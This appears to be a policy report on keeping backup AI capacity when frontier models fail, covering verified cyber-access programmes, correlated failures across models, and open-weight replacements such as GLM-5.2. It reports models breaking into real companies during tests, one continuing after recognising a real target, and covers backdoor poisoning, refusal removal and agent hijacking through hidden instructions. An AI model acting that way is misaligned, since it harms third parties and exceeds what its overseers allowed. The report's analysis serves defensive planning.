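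No public body supplied the replacement. Hugging Face used its own hardware and a model from a Chinese company, though it also reported the intrusion to law enforcement and worked with outside forensic specialists. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) points out that an American ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused. He doesn't consider open-weight models from other countries, which might have done some of the work.

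OpenMined mentions reports that the United States is weighing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models and that China is considering limits on foreign access to its most capable systems. China could not take back weights that a company had already downloaded, which is another reason to choose a model early, but the United States could still forbid the company to use them.

Hugging Face's advice doesn't oblige anyone to keep a replacement ready. Covino and colleagues note that federal law doesn't even require labs to report incidents involving their internal models. They want a federal strategy that helps defenders by giving agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure access to the strongest cyber models. Hugging Face might not have belonged to any of those groups, even though much of the AI industry relies on it.

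### Would verified access have been enough?

The labs would rather solve the lockout by vetting defenders in advance. A lab checks an applicant's identity and work, then loosens the filters on that account. This gives the lab some of the outside information that a text filter lacks, and it keeps the loosened model away from unvetted users. Defenders get a stronger model than they could run themselves, and they need no hardware to run it.

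Such programmes existed before the attack. OpenAI started its programme in February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company began a limited preview of a specialised security model in May, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme only after the attack.

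Earlier membership would have given Hugging Face another tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, but using it would have been awkward because it was one of the models that had carried out the attack. Nobody has shown that a model would misreport what other copies of itself had done. Still, a victim that doesn't yet know who attacked it might be giving the evidence to the attacker's own system.

Anthropic's programme covered its Opus and Sonnet models at the time, but not Fable. Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of Monday 13 July and published its disclosure that Thursday. Even if it had applied on the Monday, it might have had to wait until Wednesday for permission to do a few hours' work. Approval can come faster. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Claude's filters in the morning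 and had Anthropic's approval within three hours. This is a single case, and the researcher had a public record in the field, but Hugging Face is also well known.

Even with approval, a log of a real theft could conceivably have set off Anthropic's filters, because Anthropic kept some categories, including mass theft of data, closed to everyone. Members also had to let Anthropic retain their data, so the credentials in Hugging Face's log would have ended up on another company's servers.

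Both labs have since widened their programmes. In August, Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Fable 5 blocks cyber work that could serve either attack or defence, and promised more defenders access to its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October, lists three tiers. The most basic, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis and includes recent Mythos models.

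That programme would have suited Hugging Face much better than what Anthropic offered in July, if Hugging Face had signed up beforehand. Anthropic still aims to decide on applications within two days. An applicant has to supply identity documents and business details and confirm that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. On most business products, an administrator then has to switch the access on. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work, and it requires most members to let it retain their data. Outside specialists need separate approval to use the programme for a client. This takes about a week, so a victim that called in a forensic firm would want one that was already approved.

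OpenAI made a similar change after the attack. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's cybersecurity filters for incident response and other routine defence. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for approved security research and testing.

A model may still refuse requests after its filters are removed, because it learned some refusals in training. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Most of those requests are very different from reading a log, so the figures don't show that Blue would have been inadequate for Hugging Face. But they suggest that a responder who needs to rebuild an exploit to see what it did would need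 Red.

Blue membership also loosens safeguards on only some models. Members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI now applies its standard safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra under Blue and reduces refusals on that model only for organisations with Red. A contract doesn't guarantee approval, and the looser setting stays off until someone enables it.

An organisation that had joined one of these programmes before an attack could probably have analysed a log like Hugging Face's with a hosted model. One that applied during the attack might have waited longer for approval than the analysis takes. Verified access, like an open-weight model, therefore has to be set up in advance, and it is easier to lose. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The June order had already cut off Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners, all of whom Anthropic had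 vetted, and a similar order could cut off Defense Access. A security team that can afford both should arrange an approved account for the stronger model and a tested open-weight model in case the account doesn't work.

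## Do systems from different developers fail together?

A security team that keeps both an approved account and an open-weight model is relying on the two not failing at the same time. Engineers who design redundant machinery make the same kind of assumption, and they have a simple way to estimate how well it holds.

### The calculation for two systems

Suppose, for illustration, a lab's model and its backstop each have a 0.05 chance of being unavailable when someone needs them. If they fail independently, the chance that both are down is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or one in 400.

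Common-cause failures spoil this calculation. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy, and credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on them since the 1970s. The most basic method for estimating them is the beta-factor model, which assigns a fraction of each system's failures, called beta (β), to a cause that disables every system at once. The version in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software company's guide, ignores the possibility that separate faults happen to coincide. Keeping that possibility, the chance that two systems are down together is roughly

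βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is each system's chance of failure. If a fifth of failures have a shared cause, this comes to 0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)² = 0.0116, more than four times the figure for independent systems.

The shared cause accounts for 0.01 of the 0.0116 chance of losing both systems, so adding a third system of the same kind lowers the chance of losing them all only to about 0.0101. Halving beta, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, lowers it to about 0.007 with just two systems. Anyone paying for a backstop should therefore look for shared causes to remove before buying more systems.

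### More systems also mean more chances of harm

So far, success has meant that at least one system still works. That standard suits a bank that needs to keep its customer service running, but not the prevention of harm, because a model that breaks into a hospital's network does damage however well the other models behave. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of a harmful failure in a given period, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Adding a sixth developer with the same risk raises it to 26%.

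A public model open to everyone would be one more system whose safeguards could fail. A model on warm standby, with no users until an emergency, would add less risk, though someone could still steal its weights.

When shared causes account for a fifth of each developer's failures (a beta of 0.2), more failures fall on the same day. Harm then happens slightly less often, because the chance that at least one of the five developers fails drops from 23% to about 19%. But the chance that all five fail together, leaving a user with no working alternative, rises from about one in three million to one in a hundred.

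### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped to get independent failures by having different people write the same program. In N-version programming, a computer runs several separately written versions and accepts the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in a 1984 experiment, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

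Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on another million. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

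If the programs had failed independently at their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million tests. They actually did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then all involved programs from both universities, so a teacher or textbook that the students at one university had in common would not explain them.

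Many of the shared mistakes came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer knew that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a version that shared several faults with others.

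Knight and Leveson limited their result to the problem they had set, and thought that adding versions might still make a system reliable enough. But it is hard to know when a system is reliable enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence for systems that must almost never fail. A backstop for emergency calls would have the same problem, since a few successful drills are little evidence that joint failures would happen only once in a generation.

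*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, the 48 programs came from five coding agents running 23 models, and they too showed substantial common failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, 224 programming problems in all. Majority voting brought less than half the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single model. Mixed groups still did better than groups of programs from one model, so using different models helps somewhat.

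### Models that give the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. In the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

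Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A better backstop may therefore share more of a frontier model's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any of the 20 firms, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them independently. The simulation covered CVs, but a defender who takes the same attack log from one provider to the next could similarly be turned down by every one.

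Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for chance more carefully than earlier work. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, they compared 38 models in pairs (703 in total) on ten benchmarks. They allowed for each model's error rate and for how tempting each question's wrong options were to other models. On average, the pairs still shared more errors than these two factors would predict.

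Tieman and Markou then looked for a way to tell in advance which pairs of models would share errors. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' texts had in common, after correcting for the mix of characters in them. The least similar pairs had 48% less excess agreement on wrong answers than the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the answers did not help predict shared errors. A buyer could run the compression test on a model it was considering as a backstop without seeing the model's weights, but Tieman and Markou have not yet checked whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group more reliable.

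Some shared errors occur in work that public bodies might give to a backstop, such as answering legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

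That result is a bigger problem for voting, which relies on models making different mistakes, than for a backstop. A bank that has lost its usual model needs a replacement that is running and about as accurate. A second model can meet that need even if it shares most of the first one's mistakes.

Shared errors matter more when people consult several models for a second opinion. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they always moved together. These models are now old, and some of the correlation is unavoidable because surprising events lead all forecasters to make errors. Still, Spiro puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at only 0.1 to 0.3.

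By a standard formula, N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation r are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that ten agents running the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the same formula, Spiro's three models from three companies are equivalent to about 1.2.

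*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that any claim of too much agreement depends on how much agreement the researcher expected. Two models can both miss a question that is hard for everyone without having anything unusual in common. The objection weakens claims about why models agree, but it matters less to someone choosing a backstop. Knight and Leveson pointed out that, in operation, it only mattered that their programs failed on the same input. The reason for a shared failure still affects the remedy, because a model with different training data could avoid an error that came from the data but would probably still struggle with a question that is hard for every model.

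### From wrong answers to failed safeguards

These experiments measured whether models know the law, write correct code or forecast well, and none of them tested a safeguard. Labs build their safeguards largely separately from these abilities, so two labs' models could miss the same exam question and still have very different filters.

The 60% from Helm measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A beta requires knowing how often a single cause makes both fail, so the 60% can't serve as one either.

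The studies are most relevant when one AI system is used to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A public model auditing a frontier lab's model would probably miss some faults for the same reason, even with full access to the logs.

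There is much less evidence about filters and refusals. Inputs that defeat one model's safeguards often work on other companies' models too, particularly if the models have similar designs. Filters can also block legitimate work. The main case is the lockout at Hugging Face, and both models that Hugging Face named came from Anthropic. Researchers could test whether different labs' models refuse the same legitimate work by sending one forensic log to several of them and counting the refusals. Until someone does, responders can't reliably estimate how likely a second provider is to help after the first has refused.

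### One testing company and four labs

The clearest example of a shared cause disabling safeguards at several labs came from Irregular, a contractor in Tel Aviv with about 45 employees that tests how well new models can attack computer systems. In a typical test, described in The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular tells a model to attack a target inside an isolated environment. In the spring of 2026, some of these environments had a working internet connection by mistake.

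Anthropic discovered its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to check its tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, involving six runs and three models. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

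In one test, Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually identified the system as real but continued the attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

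The attacks used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic had deliberately switched off its usual filters and monitoring for these tests, and says they would have blocked this behaviour. That may well be true, but with them off, the main safeguard left was the test environment, which was supposed to be sealed but wasn't.

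Meta had a similar incident with its Muse Spark 1.1 model. Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* reports that Meta confirmed the breach and attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. In a separate test from the one involving Hugging Face, an OpenAI model broke into a website that had the same name as its fictional target, which closely resembles what Opus 4.7 did.

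In September, Google became the last of the four AI labs to confirm a breach, saying that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then confirmed that the breaches involving all four labs were part of the same issue.

Two other incidents that summer looked similar but had different causes. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face by exploiting a software flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

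| Developer | What its model did in the test | How it reached the internet | Irregular's error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | Connection left open by mistake | Yes |
| Meta | Broke into a third-party service | Connection left open by mistake | Yes |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems | Connection left open by mistake | Yes |
| OpenAI | Broke into a website with its target's name | Connection left open by mistake | Yes |
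| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Exploited an unknown software flaw | No |
| Anthropic (UK government test) | Took unauthorised actions online | Testers allowed access | No |

If four labs each had a 0.05 chance of such a failure and failed independently, the chance of all four failing would be about six in a million. Here, a single supplier's mistake was enough to make all four fail. Constantin therefore sees the episode as a problem of managing suppliers rather than of four labs losing control of their models. That is mostly right, but it understates the models' part. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, and Opus 4.7 carried on after it had recognised a real target.

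The research model's decision to stop suggests that differences between models can limit the damage even when the cause is shared. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, since the three models faced different tests that nobody had designed for comparison.

No customer appears to have lost service because of these breaches. They matter for a backstop because a public lab could easily have hired Irregular too. Its model could then have attacked real companies through the same open connection, even with a different owner and entirely different training data. The lab would have avoided this if it had used a different tester or done its own check of the network before each test.

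One advantage of a shared supplier is that it can warn its other clients about a fault found at one of them. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July and told Irregular what it had found on 27 July, and Irregular says it informed the relevant developers late that month. But the public learned about the four companies' breaches one at a time over seven weeks. A public operator that was not a client of Irregular might have spent those weeks running tests with a similar mistake.

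### Data, computing power and governments

Training data is probably the hardest shared cause to remove. Spiro suggests that the forecasting models made similar errors because they learned from much of the same public internet, although similar training from human feedback and similar architectures could also explain the overlap. Some developers also train models on the outputs of other companies' models. This method, called distillation, can pass on mistakes along with skills. A public model trained in either way could repeat a frontier lab's errors without using any of its code.

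Different owners can also depend on the same equipment. Most large models, including those of public projects, rely on Nvidia chips, and labs rent computing power from a small number of companies. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. The companies gave different explanations, although the timing made it look as if something they shared had failed. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed infrastructure problems. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis.

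Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok suffer overlapping service outages* notes that Google had not acknowledged any incident and that nobody had demonstrated a shared cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence. But SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so the failure in Memphis affected other companies that used its machines. A customer who pays for two AI services often can't find out whether both run in the same building.

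Governments can also cause systems from different developers to fail together. In June, the US government withdrew Anthropic's newest models and held back OpenAI's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing* (2026) adds that President Trump signed an executive order that month setting up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme could catch dangerous flaws early, but the same officials may examine every leading American model, so a new worry about cyberattacks, for example, could delay several of them at once.

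The breaches at Irregular could have led a government to suspend models from four labs at once. If it had learned in one week that all four labs' models had broken into real companies, it might have acted before anyone traced the problem to one contractor. A customer with accounts at all four labs would then have needed a model on its own machines.

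## Open-weight models as the replacement

A customer that needs to run a model on its own machines can download an open-weight one today, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. How much of a lost service the model can restore depends on the customer's hardware and on how far the model trails the best closed models, whose weights the labs keep private.

### How far behind they are

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months, counted from the release of a closed model to the release of an open-weight model that scores about as well. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap on its index, which combines many benchmarks, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so a four-month lag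 can be a bigger difference in ability than it sounds.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from February, and matched a model from the previous November in the simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 in the simulations. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its internal tests through most of 2025. It trusts the simulations less because it has only a few, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up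 for them.

The American counterpart, CAISI, estimated a similar lag for hacking but a longer one for general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) as equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and GPT-5.5 78%. On a well-known public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 was only 6 points behind GPT-5.5.

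A developer can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, but not on one it has never seen. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's private test suggests the same, though it is only one data point. A buyer should therefore treat the lag in months as a minimum for long programming jobs.

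Two stronger models have appeared since. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. By Z.ai's own measurements, reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it scored 54% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working exploits. That is more than double GLM-5.2's score but well below Mythos 5's 78%.

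The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026), puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their estimates don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

### Which jobs can tolerate the lag

A model that is six months behind can still do what the best models did six months ago. If a benefits office has been happy with a hosted model it adopted last winter, a current open-weight model should be able to do the same work. On some tasks there is hardly any gap. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both answered about 91% of CAISI's graduate-level science questions correctly.

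Open-weight models also seem able to read logs after an attack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Hugging Face's experience a few weeks later fits that result. Graphistry's researchers also suspected that Z.ai had illegally distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, GLM-5.2 may have inherited some mistakes from the models it would replace.

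Judging by the private programming test, a company whose AI agents maintain its software would lose more. The lag matters most to teams that hunt for unknown flaws, such as the Glasswing partners. On CAISI's version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. An outside auditor using an open-weight model to check a lab's failed model would have a similar problem, because the lab's model would probably be newer and more capable.

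### What it takes to keep one ready

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to its developer's page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*. It uses about 40 billion of them for each token, or word fragment, that it reads or writes, but the server still has to hold them all. Other pages list 743 or 753 billion, a difference too small to change the hardware needed.

A parameter takes up two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Multiplying by 744 billion gives the size of the weights. The server also needs room for the text it is working on. vLLM's *GLM-5.2* (2026), a set of instructions for a widely used program that runs models, gives these minimums:

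| Precision | Weights, by multiplication | Minimum memory (vLLM) | What would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,488 GB | 1,786 GB | Two servers with eight H200 chips each |
| 8 bits | 744 GB | 893 GB | One server with eight H200 chips |
| 4 bits | 372 GB | 558 GB | One server with newer B200 or B300 chips |

One H200 server has 1,128 GB of memory, so the 8-bit version fits with memory left over. Nvidia's 4-bit version needs more memory than 4 bits per parameter would take, because Nvidia left parts of the model at higher precision. *GLM-5.2-W4AFP8* describes another 4-bit version that runs on H200 chips and leaves enough memory for the model's full context of a million tokens. Its publisher reports no measurable loss of quality, which a buyer should check on its own tasks.

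*GLM-5.2-FP8* lists compatible standard Dell servers with either AMD or Nvidia chips, so a backstop could avoid depending on Nvidia, which most labs use.

The number of servers needed depends on how many people use the model at once. If an agency has 10,000 staff and one in twenty has a request running at any moment, its servers must handle 500 requests at once. vLLM's suggested starting limit is 32 simultaneous requests on a server with eight B200 chips, so the agency would need 16 servers, or 128 chips. But that limit leaves room for very long documents. If most requests were short and each server could handle four times as many, four servers would be enough. A forensic team running 20 agents needs only one server.

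On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and would have paid $6.12 with GLM-5.2 at its maker's advertised price. Such prices are a poor guide to the cost of a warm standby, because servers also cost money while idle. An agency that used its own servers for routine work between emergencies could recover some of their cost and would find faults in the installation sooner.

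CAISI's set-up is a useful example of how to test an installation. It ran the 8-bit version on its servers and repeated two of Z.ai's published benchmarks to check that neither the compression nor a wrong setting had damaged the model. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, as vLLM's standard commands also do. An organisation that plans to download the model during an emergency would therefore depend on Hugging Face, which suffered a serious break-in last July. Such an organisation should keep its own copy of the weights and the software.

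Upgrading from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shouldn't require new hardware, since Z.ai kept the same architecture. Kimi K3 is much larger. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 1,400 GB at 4 bits each, not counting the extra memory needed to run the model. Kimi K3's licence exempts internal use but requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A public body that wanted to serve other organisations would have to check whether this requirement applied to it. GLM-5.2's MIT licence has no such condition.

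### Nobody can recall the weights

If Z.ai went bankrupt, a hospital's copy of GLM-5.2 would keep working. A government could forbid the hospital to use the model, but it could not have the developer switch it off, which is what happened to Fable 5. AISI adds that the developer can't change the model either, so a bank can keep the version it has validated.

The same permanence makes flaws hard to repair. Anthropic could apply its new classifier to every Fable 5 user at once. The maker of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but each user has to hear about it, test it and install it, and an attacker can keep using the old one.

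Some flaws in open-weight models may be deliberate. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites research by Anthropic and AISI in which 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The institute acknowledges no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in a Chinese model. If a backstop model were idle for most of the year, its owner would also have few chances to notice a backdoor.

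Most safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, require control over access to the model, so developers can't enforce them on a downloaded copy. Refusals learned in training remain in the weights, but users can remove them by further training or by editing the weights directly, a technique called abliteration. AISI rarely needed either method. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

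Modified copies are already in circulation. Blackfrost, a Las Vegas company, says it has removed the refusals from GLM-5.2 in its version, *GLM-5.2-DERISKED-BF16*. It aims the model at security teams that need realistic attacks to test their defences. That need is legitimate, but the model will also help any attacker who downloads it. Blackfrost is promoting its own product, so buyers should test its claim. This single example also doesn't show how many people use such models.

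The operator of a backstop can put new safeguards around the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. With a classifier like this, a public operator could filter ordinary users' requests and let verified forensic teams use the model unfiltered. One set of servers could then largely meet the conflicting demands on a backstop. The safeguards would not affect copies that other people run, but those copies exist whether or not anyone builds a backstop.

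### How safe the leading Chinese models are

CAISI gave 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. This result is starker than the earlier ones, but compatible with them if GLM-5.2 refuses mainly in response to a stated bad intention, which an attacker can leave out. This weakness is also why the model is useful to a forensic team.

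Agent hijacking is a more direct danger to that team. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. A responder's model is an obvious target because it reads files that an attacker may have written. None of the published attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than American closed ones.

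The Manhattan Institute bases its warning about Chinese models on an older CAISI study, from 2025. In that study, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models, and its agents were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked. These figures probably overstate GLM-5.2's weaknesses. The study also found that OpenAI's open-weight model resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open weights alone do not make a model easy to hijack.

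CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in the success of American AI companies, and SaferAI's Henry Papadatos opposes open releases of dangerous capabilities. Both might be inclined to judge a Chinese open-weight model harshly, so CAISI's favourable findings on hijacking are more convincing. According to its published method, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without added filters and compared it with American models that had their filters on. This comparison fairly reflects what users get, but it is a poor way to judge how well the developers trained the models.

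Some Chinese models also appear to write worse code for certain users. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics such as Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen both sell security services to American clients, but their tests are easy to repeat. A public body could give the model it plans to use as a backstop the same programming tasks with and without its own name in the prompt, and compare the results.

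### Restrictions in the United States and China

The United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October 2026. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that it had not put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over alleged distillation. He describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American open-weight models. A procurement ban could leave private companies free to use GLM-5.2 while stopping a public agency from offering it as a backstop. If the technical defences work, Chinese developers will learn less from American models and could fall further behind.

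China may restrict the supply first. On 16 October its ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed 40 additions to the country's list of controlled exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. The draft thresholds for models include 10²⁶ computing operations, two trillion parameters and a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. If meeting any one of these is enough, Kimi K3 would be covered because of its size. GLM-5.2 is well below the size threshold, but a successor of the same size could be covered because of its ranking.

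The draft's controls don't cover foreigners' access to Chinese models through apps and hosted services. That access is less useful as a backstop than the weights, because only the weights would make a user independent.

The consultation was to run until 15 November, but one part of the rules took effect at once. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and must also register exports under way. It is unclear what counts as exporting a model, but licensing a technology abroad requires registration, and that might include putting weights online under an open licence. Users who expect to download a better model every few months should plan for the possibility that the releases stop.

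### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, wants American companies to provide a steady alternative. The leading labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, a legal protection that would let them cooperate against security threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. The institute proposes requiring any lab that uses this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

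It argues that American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so developers can't plan around them. It cites Hugging Face's figures for the year to February 2026, in which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads and American models 36.5%. Among the larger models, 81% of Chinese releases had one of two permissive licences, compared with 29% of American releases.

A release schedule would let anyone who keeps a backstop test each new model when it arrived and replace the old one. It would also give them a supplier outside the reach of Chinese export controls. If the lab later failed or lost interest, its earlier models would still work. American agencies that can't buy Chinese models would benefit most. But the lab would provide only the weights, so someone would still have to pay for the servers and staff.

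The institute accepts that the releases must be strong enough to beat Chinese models and safe enough to publish, and says only a narrow range of models would meet both conditions. Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, so an American lab that wanted to beat them would have to publish models newer than that. In October 2026, a six-month-old model from Anthropic or OpenAI would have been Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. AISI singled out those two for some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. An independent evaluator seems very unlikely to approve the full release of either.

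A lab could instead publish a version with weaker hacking skills. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so the evaluator would have to test the version without them. The lab would therefore need to leave the dangerous skills out rather than rely on training the model to refuse. Such a model could keep a benefits office running, but it would be less useful to a forensic team that has to understand an exploit, which might still prefer GLM-5.2.

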